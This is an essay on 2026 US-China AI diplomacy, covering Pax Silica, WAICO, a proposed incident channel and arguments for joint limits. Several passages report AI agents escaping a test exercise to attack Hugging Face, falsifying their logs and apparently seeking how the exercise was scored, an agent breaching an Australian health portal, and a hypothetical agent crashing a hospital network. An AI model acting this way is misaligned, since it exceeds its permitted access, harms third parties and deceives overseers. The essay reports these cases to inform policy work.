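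Pax Silica is not really a coalition of democracies. Its members include Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* views the group favorably but acknowledges that critics have complained about the absence of Canada and Mexico. Washington chose members for what they contribute to a supply chain, such as minerals, money or chip factories. That is sensible for the group's purpose, but it means the group cannot claim the democratic authority that Anthropic wants behind the rules.

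The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, comes closest to addressing safety when it calls trustworthy AI systems "essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity". The rest is about investment, minerals, data centres, unfair trade and the protection of sensitive technology. No signatory promises to test a model or report an accident. The AI Opportunity statement, which 35 governments signed in Washington in June 2026, covers innovation, research, computing infrastructure, energy and minerals, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*.

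On 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other members: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The full text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) defines what the members want to protect as the "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" behind AI supply chains. A footnote explains that for some participants "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence, so not all the allies have adopted Trump's word.

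The signatories resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five. Four deal with pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and secure logistics hubs. The fifth, on "SI security and resilience", could take up dangerous models if its members chose to. The declaration treats technology as sensitive if its "misuse" could threaten national security, which would cover a model that helps with cyberattacks. But the drafters were mostly concerned with theft and hostile control. *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, an Israel National News report on the signing, lists preventing leaks of sensitive knowledge as a central objective.

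Friendly countries work together on model safety mainly through the network of AI safety institutes. Of its ten founding members, all but Canada, France and Kenya appear on The National's list. The network has published a testing guide and runs joint exercises, while Pax Silica has so far produced nothing similar. But the institutes only advise on how to test. No coalition of democracies yet has the power to keep a dangerous model off the market, which Amodei's plan would require.

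### The letter to 35 governments

In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the AI Opportunity statement. The letter urges them to "choose deliberately" and warns that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China, but an American official told Reuters that a country could not credibly be a trusted partner while joining "an initiative designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI", according to CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*.

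The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when Washington meant to send it or whether officials would change it first. Kazakhstan probably prompted the draft by joining Pax Silica in June and the Chinese-led WAICO three weeks later. In October, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* described it as still the only country known to be in both.

The threat is stronger for some recipients than for others. Pax Silica members can take part in shared investment in AI projects, and would lose that opportunity if expelled. Reuters describes the June statement as a symbolic agreement on a "common purpose", so governments that signed only that statement would lose little besides American goodwill.

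The letter forbids membership of a rival organisation, but it does not forbid all work with China on AI. Australia signed the San Francisco Declaration five days before it agreed to its AI dialogue with Beijing.

Responding to reports of the letter, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said every country has the right to choose its partners (ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides*, 2026). After the San Francisco signing, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily argued in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* that taking part in AI governance should not be "a privilege granted by a handful of countries." That complaint is fair when applied to rules for everyone, but less fair when applied to Pax Silica, which has hardly tried to write any.

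### Rules for countries that did not write them

Ryan objects to Amodei's coalition on principle. He argues that a system for managing risk needs verification, so inspectors must be able to go wherever the danger is, including outside the coalition. The system also needs legitimacy, which he thinks comes from giving those who must obey the rules some part in writing them. He points out that developing countries with weak hospitals and poor cyber defences are among the most exposed to a disaster, yet appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits. He writes that the nuclear age produced alliances, but also a non-proliferation treaty and an inspection agency designed "for rivals as well as friends".

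Ryan's objection applies to limits that China would also have to keep, which leaves much of Amodei's plan unaffected. A coalition can test and block its own members' models without asking anyone else, and American companies make the most capable ones. Ryan concedes that inspection may be very hard. He recalls that talks on checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, after a decade of work, when the United States rejected the draft. He sees this as a reason to start early, though a supporter of the coalition could fairly use it to argue for starting with countries that are willing to be inspected.

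The usual reply to Ryan is that a small group can set a standard that others adopt later. Anthropic's version describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which a strong lead attracts partners and the bigger coalition then spreads its norms. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is some precedent, since China did not join until 1992, more than twenty years after it took effect. But the Soviet Union, then America's main rival, had been in the treaty from the start, and America's main rival in AI is China.

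A closer example is Zhipu AI, which signed the Seoul commitments even though the commitments probably drew on policies that American developers had already published. This shows that a Chinese company will accept a standard it did not write, at least when the standard is voluntary and the organisers invite the company to sign.

Apart from any invitation, outsiders adopt a standard because it is useful to them or because they need it to sell something. Usefulness may be enough for testing methods, which a Chinese laboratory can take from a public guide without anyone's permission. For a rule that costs developers money, such as holding back a model that fails a test, coalition members would need to refuse to buy from developers who ignore it. That pressure would have little effect in Anthropic's hopeful scenario, because Chinese companies would already have lost those customers and would have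 no sales to protect. They and their government could turn instead to WAICO, where 29 countries have already signed the founding agreement.

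## The case for narrow talks on shared dangers

Supporters of narrow talks think the United States and China can keep competing over AI and still cooperate wherever an accident would hurt both. They assume only that both governments fear some of the same things, such as a runaway agent or a terrorist with a capable model. They don't ask Beijing to accept rules that other countries wrote or Washington to trust Beijing.

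### Who wants narrow talks, and why

R. David Edelman, a former official who took part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, told the Brookings podcast that the US and Chinese governments may not trust each other but "absolutely have to talk", because AI could destabilise both their relationship and global security. He pointed to the Cold War, as American officials had before the Geneva talks. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Washington and Moscow cooperated on nuclear safety in that period to prevent unintended detonations.

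Edelman also pointed out the weak point in this comparison. No state has a monopoly on AI, which companies developed with a lot of help from universities. A Soviet general had a fair idea where his warheads were, but an American Treasury Secretary cannot know what every AI agent at every American company is doing.

In July 2026, Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, gave a more hard-nosed reason for talks. She said they show Americans where China is going with AI, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Without them, she thought, Washington would struggle to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade an American hawk, but Chinese officials can read it too, and delegates who expect the other side to look for weaknesses will not say much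 about their own accidents.

Bessent's reasons have changed over the year. In May he said the United States could hold AI talks because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He treated the existing lead as enough to start talks, while Anthropic wants to build a bigger lead and expects talks to go best once that happens.

By October he was also explaining why Beijing would want to talk. He told Axios that the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are" (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He said their minds had changed partly because Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

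This is an American account of what Chinese officials think, and the worries they express publicly are partly different. Brown notes that China's spy chief warned in September of AI being used for "cognitive" warfare against the government. A government worried about subversion and one worried about hacking can both want to be told about a runaway agent, but they may disagree about which other incidents justify a call.

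### Where Chinese and American documents overlap

The paper by Siddiqui and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to find subjects for such talks. The researchers took 430 passages from 44 documents, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They rated the overlap on a subject as strong if most of the material showed the two countries understanding it in the same way, moderate if there was some shared understanding with important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

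| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about the system; poor reliability | Using AI itself to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
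| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The researchers recommend that governments discuss how to test models for capabilities that matter to national security, and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors. Technical standards bodies would discuss reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, but only for the safety of commercial products. An existing industry coalition on labelling AI-generated content could bring in Chinese companies, and unofficial dialogues could discuss newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain amount of computing power. The researchers did not sort topics into suitable and unsuitable ones, and they warn that common ground is not necessarily where talks would do the most good.

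So the governments take a harder subject, on which the paper found only moderate overlap, and leave most of the easier ones to others. This division is sensible. Washington and Beijing strongly agree, for example, that users should know how an AI system works, but neither needs a presidential summit to act on that.

The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities obscures a difference in how the two sides define the danger. In American documents, the test was how much a model adds to what someone building a weapon could already do with the internet. A Chinese state-linked evaluator listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. One 2024 version of a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft omitted it. Two delegations could agree that chemical weapons are a danger without noticing at first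 that one meant prohibited answers and the other meant a model's capabilities.

The theft of model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work, is a better subject. Both countries' documents called for protection against it, and neither government would want a criminal gang to have a stolen frontier model.

The weak grade for disclosure makes the incident channel less promising, because the channel depends on companies and governments telling others what went wrong. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive branch documents, so the paper largely compares China with an administration that has left office.

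### How an incident channel would work

The two governments agreed in September to create the channel but have not published a design for it. 최's October article *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의* cited a South China Morning Post report that working-level teams hoped to settle a basic framework before the APEC meeting in Shenzhen and leave the operating details for later. The teams were also considering a standing body that would include researchers and people from industry.

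Outsiders, including the specialists who spoke to VOA, have gone further. The most detailed proposal is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a provisional paper by Karson and Koh for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It proposes a voluntary channel, limited to technical facts about urgent incidents, that the two sides would also use routinely so that it works in an emergency.

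A hypothetical case shows what each part of the design has to do. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on hacking exercises. The agent gets onto the internet and into a Chengdu hospital's network, where the admissions system stops working. Chinese engineers see an intrusion that seems to come from the United States.

Paul Triolo puts domestic reporting duties first because American officials will have nothing to pass on unless the company notices that its agent has escaped and tells them. If the law doesn't require a report, the company's lawyers may well advise it to wait until it knows more. Karson and Koh consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries, but they would still start building the channel now because it will take time and the risks are growing quickly.

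**The threshold for notice.** American officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing. The proposals differ more on this than they first appear to:

- Triolo's likely trigger is unauthorised access, so a notice would go out once the Americans learned that the agent had entered the hospital's network.
- Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. They would act when the hospital could no longer admit patients.
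- Karson and Koh define an incident as a sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. One hospital might not qualify.

A low threshold could overwhelm the staff with trivial notices, while a high one would delay the warning until the damage was done. Karson and Koh propose three tiers of use, which would probably solve this problem. Technical staff could exchange short notices about any confirmed intrusion, and the two governments could reserve the alarm for incidents that hurt people.

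The notice has to reach technical staff in Beijing who can understand it. Triolo thinks such staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. For the American side, Karson and Koh suggest the State Department, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with frontier developers. For the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration.

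They prefer civilian agencies because they expect political quarrels to disrupt military contacts more easily. The existing telephone link between the two defence ministries also requires 48 hours' notice, so the hospital in Chengdu would be without its admissions system for two days before the ministries could speak. A common model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which was created under a 1987 US-Soviet agreement and operates around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, warns against repeating its limitations.

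Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A useful first notice could be short, explaining that the agent was under test and that nobody had ordered an attack, and listing the addresses the agent was using and how to block them. The company would not have to hand over the model or describe the exercise. The software flaw that let the agent in is harder to deal with, because the hospital needs to know about it to repair its network, but American hospitals may run the same software.

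Karson and Koh would bar the governments from using the channel to argue about who was responsible for an incident. This rule usefully prevents accusations, but it should not stop a government from admitting that an agent came from its own country. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom AFP quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. In Chengdu, that assurance would matter more than any technical detail.

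Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. She told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or similarly critical infrastructure, should reach both countries' leaders quickly. Technical staff could probably handle a broken admissions system at one hospital, unless patients died or the AI agent spread to other networks.

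Sisson's two categories are hard to apply when the Chinese engineers don't yet know which one they are dealing with. If the Americans say nothing for a day, Chinese leaders may hear about a foreign attack from their own security services first. A nuclear case could leave much less time. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* relays experts' warning that the two governments might have only minutes.

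### How late the warnings came in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best available test of the first step, because it also began with agents that escaped from an exercise. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

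If the same thing had happened in Chengdu, the channel would have been useless for more than a week, because the company itself did not know and so nobody in Washington could have warned Beijing. The governments therefore need a way for the victim's side to ask, without waiting for a warning, whether an intrusion came from the other country. They also need to require companies to search their records when asked. The search could still mislead if an agent had falsified its logs, as OpenAI's did.

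A reliable account of the motive took longer still. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. It concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to understand how the exercise was scored, a motive that a Chinese official watching a hospital go offline would have been unlikely to guess.

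The second incident is closer to the invented case because it crossed a border and involved health data. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, and AFP reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the intrusion. Neither report gives the date of the breach or of the first warning to Australian officials, so they don't show how long the warning took. As an American ally, Australia also has more contacts in Washington to turn to than China does, and China's security services would have more reason to suspect an attack.

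### Substitutes, chips and the limits of the relationship

A government under pressure to regulate AI can point to its talks with China instead of acting, and events in 2026 lend this worry some support. Karson and Koh noted that after the Beijing summit in May, Bessent expected discussions on a "protocol" for keeping powerful models from non-state actors to start within four to eight weeks. The first exchange came only in September. In October, Bessent told Axios that executives who fear losing control of their models "should slow down." He also said that the American government's own reviews of models were voluntary, though it reserved the right to intervene.

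The former officials in Chow's report thought that even dialogue for its own sake would help American security. Edelman told Brookings that nobody wants a conversation for its own sake, a position that is easier to defend. An incident channel puts some pressure on both governments to act at home, because it works only if companies report their accidents. Sam Bresnick also wanted the talks to cover what each country could do within its own system. If neither government has strengthened its reporting rules a year from now, the critics will have been right about this dialogue.

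Another worry is that Beijing will demand chips in return for talks. In Geneva, Chinese delegates reportedly asked for relief from technology restrictions, and Karson and Koh acknowledge that China has previously sought concessions for joining bilateral mechanisms. They think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly the same danger, because neither would then gain by stalling the talks. They see signs of such a shared view in Washington's reaction to Mythos and in Xi's repeated calls for systems to warn of AI emergencies.

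Events so far support the advocates of narrow talks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent left chip controls out of the proposal he made to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Beijing agreed to a channel within the week. In November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI despite the new American chip rules. Bessent then said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, Rediff reported.

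But Beijing gave up very little by agreeing to a channel that did not exist yet. It could still ask for something in return when it is time to staff the channel and share real information, and the link to the trade talks makes that easier. According to 최, the two sides had originally planned to negotiate on AI separately but disagreed over scope and timing.

But China has much better bargaining tools than a telephone line for incidents. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium and other critical minerals to the United States, and that suspension was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Beijing would surely use mineral exports as leverage before it used the incident line.

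Chris McGuire warned that the September result may be close to the most the relationship allows, but this limits what talks can achieve more than it argues against holding them. He also said that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence between them. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but thought that a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. It is too early to know whether it would be. But George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two governments might pick something easy to show results. For that reason alone, AI could keep slipping down the agenda.

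Even if McGuire is right, the incident channel is worth finishing, because both governments have already agreed to it in writing. The limit matters more for dangers that notifying the other government cannot contain. Bessent himself worries about Chinese open-weight models that are "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones, lack guardrails and can be used anywhere in the world. When a criminal runs such a model on his own computers, no company is watching, and neither government will hear about it until something has gone wrong. The channel could then help both sides deal with the damage, but nobody could recall the model. To prevent such misuse, the two countries would need rules about what developers may release, which supporters of narrow talks have mostly left for later.

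## The case for full membership, from Beijing and from Western advocates of joint limits

Rules about which models developers may release would have to cover Chinese companies as well as American ones, so anyone who wants such rules needs China to accept them and probably to help write them. The Chinese government wants an equal voice in AI governance because it regards that as its right. Some people in the West want China included because they hope to slow frontier AI development and doubt that the United States will slow down unless China does too. The two camps use much of the same language, but they disagree about what China would be joining.

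### Beijing's argument from equal rights

Xi launched his plan for AI governance in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The plan, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), claims equal rights to develop and use AI for all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". "Social system" is the diplomatic phrase for how a country is governed, so the claim gives a one-party state the same standing as a democracy and answers in advance objections from people like Liz Truss.

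Beijing argues that because countries have equal rights, governments should agree on the rules by broad consensus, developing countries should have a bigger say, and nobody should obstruct another country's AI. The ministry opposes "exclusive groups" formed to do so, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, an obvious reference to American chip controls.

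Beijing also uses the Initiative to call for safety measures, including tests matched to a system's level of risk, systems that people can review, monitor and trace, and AI that always stays under human control. It wants states to fight misuse by terrorists and criminal groups, and it asks major powers especially to be careful with military AI. But it puts "equal emphasis on development and security", and it wants countries to move gradually and respect each other's different policies. None of these provisions would require a government to stop a training run.

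Beijing's Action Plan of July 2025, printed in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an "international public good". If AI is a public good, a country that withholds it is depriving everyone else, not just choosing its customers as a company does when it declines to sell its own product. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) takes its title from Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, who made the same point more bluntly in June 2026. Her statement was somewhat at odds with that of her colleague Guo Jiakun, who two weeks earlier had called China and the United States the two "major AI powers" and announced talks between them alone.

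Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. The reasoning seems to be that all countries share the risks of AI, but American controls restrict China and protect its competitors, so they cannot really be safety measures, even if Washington calls them that.

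This argument is partly convincing, since it is hard to see why China would keep to a burdensome limit that other countries wrote for it. But a vote on the rules does not bring a right to the hardware, just as a say in explosives law does not bring a right to buy explosives. China also does not apply the principle to itself. Its ban on mineral exports to the United States, though later suspended, was a unilateral measure against the same supply chain that the Initiative defends. A binding limit on frontier models would also restrict every country's right to develop AI, including China's, and the Initiative does not explain whether the limit or the right should take priority.

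### What WAICO can do

According to CGTN (2026), Beijing proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, the day it released the Action Plan. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 while UN Secretary-General António Guterres watched. Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres told the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", which supported Beijing's case.

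The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) include 12 Asian and 10 African countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* includes Kenya, which also helped found the network of AI safety institutes. Kenya is the only WAICO signatory known to be in that network.

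At the end of July, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed as a group (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed separately that week, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. ChinaTechNews reported that the total was 38 by mid-August.

No G7 or EU country was among WAICO's founders, and none is known to have signed since. Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, is the closest WAICO has come to a Western member. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean who analyzed the agreement article by article, expects the EU to stay out because it already has its own AI law. He thinks WAICO's promoters were mostly targeting countries in Asia and Africa.

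A Western government could observe WAICO without joining it, because the Council, WAICO's decision-making body, can admit any non-member state as an observer, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The table's line on observers comes from SESEC and the rest from Magliveras.

| Subject | Terms of the founding agreement |
|---|---|
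| Scope | Civilian AI only |
| Members | Any state, with the Council's approval |
| Observers | Non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, if the Council admits them |
| Decisions | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds of the members present and voting |
| Money | Annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union; approved gifts from other governments, companies and individuals; income from projects |
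| Entry into force | Three ratifications |
| Withdrawal | At least one year's notice |

These rules give China no veto, so a two-thirds majority could in theory outvote it in its own organisation. But China is the host, and no other known signatory comes close to it in AI, so its influence won't depend on the voting rule.

It is not clear whether the agreement is in force. Guo said China was the first to ratify it, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November 2026, the Russian news site Vesti reported. There is no known public record of the third ratification. The Russian business site Klerk.ru said the agreement entered into force on 26 November, but it gave the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. Magliveras worries that if only three countries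 ratify, two members would make a quorum.

The first three of WAICO's four purposes are to make AI available to all, cooperate on its development and close the gap between rich and poor countries. The last is to address AI's risks together and promote safe and trustworthy AI. According to Magliveras's list of the organisation's functions, members are to match supply with demand, help each other build skills, align their rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source AI. The list does not include testing models, inspecting laboratories or collecting reports of accidents. Common standards could eventually include safety tests, and Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt binding principles without a new treaty. But WAICO does not yet have a way to decide which models are too dangerous to publish, and it needs one if it is going to promote open models.

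Members also joined for other reasons. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes what it calls the first WAICO summit, held in Beijing. Iranian officials proposed the ethics department, but also called for affordable access to computing power and models and attacked "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's phrase for sanctions and export controls. One official accused the United States and Israel of using AI in a deadly attack on a school, although military AI is outside WAICO's scope.

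### Whose interests the inclusive language serves

Critics charge that Beijing talks about inclusion to gain influence. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, makes the charge most fully in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies. He expects China to use the organization (WAICO) to train officials, set technical standards and build networks until other governments accept China's approach as normal. That approach rests on "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state decides what happens on its own part of the internet. Caster argues that in practice it means state control of information, with little room for human rights law.

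Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, is less sure that WAICO is about norms at all. From the evidence so far, she sees it mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks it may give Beijing a standing group of supporters at the UN and new customers for Chinese AI, and that Chinese norms would spread more through the models and infrastructure than through documents. Her account fits the evidence better than Caster's, at least for now. Chinese models are already widely downloaded. ChinaTechNews, citing Hugging Face figures, reports that Alibaba's Qwen family passed three billion downloads in six months, while Google's Gemma had 418 million and Meta's Llama 227 million across 2026.

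China is recruiting members for WAICO. At a meeting with five Mekong countries, Wang Yi urged more of them to join and warned them against outside interference and confrontation between blocs, according to UA.News' *Wang Yi urges Lancang-Mekong nations to oppose external interference*. All of the five except Thailand are known signatories.

Beijing's defenders can answer that the United States does the same. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies accused Washington of drawing "a digital curtain" to split the world market, in remarks that ChinaTechNews quoted from Global Times. Some evidence supports him. The Trump administration promoted American open-weight models for their "geostrategic value", and its officials drafted a letter telling partners to choose between Pax Silica and rival initiatives. WAICO's terms are more open. Any state can apply, and Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO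 and Pax Silica without any known complaint from Beijing.

Before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the People's Daily that China and the United States could compete and cooperate at the same time, and that China hoped Washington would join WAICO (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). Beijing risked nothing by extending the invitation, since nobody expected Trump to accept.

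The comparison with Washington shows that a body seeking influence can also do useful safety work. It doesn't answer Caster's complaint about human rights, because a government can copy American methods and still export censorship. A better test is whether Beijing uses WAICO to accept obligations it would rather avoid. A good place to start, suggested by Blablová, is "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Studies have found some leading Chinese models more vulnerable to this than comparable Western ones. If WAICO made Chinese developers fix this before other members adopted their models, people in dozens of countries would be safer. They would also be using more Chinese AI, which critics would have to weigh against the safety gain.

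### Why some in the West want China inside the limits

Western advocates of joint limits base their case on the danger of AI, so they don't need to like the Chinese government or accept its account of equal rights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a short agreement between Trump and Xi. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 is part of the same campaign, as is the request from Maria Cantwell and her Senate colleagues for a formal agreement on frontier models.

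Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made an early version of the argument in *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024). He was replying to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

Brakel argues that the United States does better with an agreement than with a race, whether or not anyone can control such a system. If nobody can, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else. Aschenbrenner himself expected a controllable system to bring a decisive military advantage, and Brakel thinks that China or Russia, seeing this coming, would probably attack first.

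The first-strike part of Brakel's argument is the weaker one. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, and a government unsure how close its rival has come would struggle to know when or what to strike. But Brakel's case doesn't depend on this part, because anyone who thinks there is a serious chance of losing control has reason enough to want limits on both sides.

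Such a person still has to explain why one country shouldn't just stop. The usual answer is that the other would carry on, leaving the country that stopped facing the same danger with less influence over it. How hard this is to escape depends on what each government wants most. If both would rather race whatever the other does, each will break a promise to slow down as soon as it can do so undetected, so an agreement needs a way to detect cheating. If each would rather slow down as long as the other does too, they mainly need reassurance. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" puts him among those who would race regardless. Brakel is trying to persuade such people that they have misjudged what winning would bring.

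The claim that neither side can slow down alone is also a little too strong. Dario Amodei thought that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it on safety without anyone else's agreement. The claim is close to true if the two countries are nearly level, but much less so if one is far ahead. It also leaves out other countries, since a two-country limit would hold only as long as no third country could build the same models.

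Some advocates want a wider treaty for that reason. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for one, argues that the gravest risks cross borders, so a government may be unable to protect its own citizens unless it cooperates with others. In a framework convention, states usually agree on general aims first and negotiate detailed obligations later, which makes the treaty easier to join but delays its effect. The proposal also objects that a few people in a handful of companies are making choices for the whole world, and Guterres made nearly the same objection in Shanghai.

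A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, proposed a treaty-based version of WAICO, which was China's idea, with authority to harmonise safety standards, monitor members' compliance, help transfer technology and prevent its concentration. The model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The WAICO that 38 countries have signed up to can work on standards but has no monitoring powers.

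Strict limits would have drawbacks, many of them for the United States. It would give up some or all of its lead, and its companies would have to delay useful products along with dangerous ones. Inspectors might also learn things that American laboratories want to keep secret. Advocates of strict limits have to believe that the danger outweighs these drawbacks, which is partly why the debate so often returns to how likely a catastrophe is.

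### Where the two camps part

In September 2026 several heads of American AI companies, including Amodei, called for a slower pace of development. Amodei had also warned that China could overtake the United States in advanced AI and had urged Washington to tighten controls on chip exports. In Beijing's response, as reported by Khaama Press, Guo accused him of "fearmongering" and "malicious competition" and said that exclusive blocs would hold back innovation, particularly in developing countries. Khaama Press connects these remarks only to Amodei's claims about China and to the chip controls, although people sometimes read them as China's refusal to slow down. No Chinese official is known to have accepted or rejected a slowdown itself.

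Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He had also claimed that China, like him, wanted to leave the technology alone. Beijing did not confirm this, but he may have been right. Two weeks after attacking Amodei, Guo said China was ready to keep talking to Washington, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), but he did not offer any restraint on AI.

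Amodei's proposals looked like a bad deal from Beijing. If both countries slowed down together while Washington also cut off more chips, China would stay behind and lose the means to catch up. Wang Yi had already complained of "unilateral absolute advantages", and the proposals would have made such an advantage permanent.

A joint freeze on all new training would preserve the current gap between the two countries, but a joint ceiling on how capable a model may be would restrain the United States first, because Chinese developers could keep going until they reached it. Beijing therefore has less to fear from a ceiling than its officials' language suggests, and Washington has more to lose. That may explain Trump's refusal better than his strong dislike of regulation does.

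The disagreement over access to technology is harder to resolve. The Völkerrechtsblog proposal would have one organisation handle both technology transfer and monitoring, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, so a country that admitted inspectors would get technology in return. In its documents, Beijing asks for the technology but does not offer to admit inspectors. Washington refused in 2024 to trade access to chips for cooperation on safety, and has tightened its chip controls since. Western campaigners who want both joint limits and stricter chip controls are asking China to accept both restrictions while the West accepts only the limits.

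The camps also disagree about who should take part in the talks. An agreement between Trump and Xi would be quick to negotiate and would cover the countries that matter most. But Beijing has told 37 other governments that AI should not belong to the major powers, and it would have difficulty explaining to them a private deal with Washington on how far AI may advance. China could probably handle this problem by signing first and opening the agreement to others afterwards. Its partners in WAICO don't seem to mind that it already holds AI talks with the United States.

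Brakel accepts that seeking cooperation would be foolish if China were going to race ahead regardless. In 2024 he was encouraged by Xi's letter praising the work of Andrew Yao, who has warned about the dangers of AI, and by a Communist Party meeting that July where, by his account, Xi gave AI risk a prominent place. These were signs that Chinese leaders had heard the warnings, but they did not require any Chinese company to test a model or hold one back.

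## Does China act on severe AI risks at home?

By November 2026 several Chinese developers had started to limit what they released. Alibaba announced its latest Qwen model without publishing the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of their new models before release, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. A month earlier China's Commerce Ministry had proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

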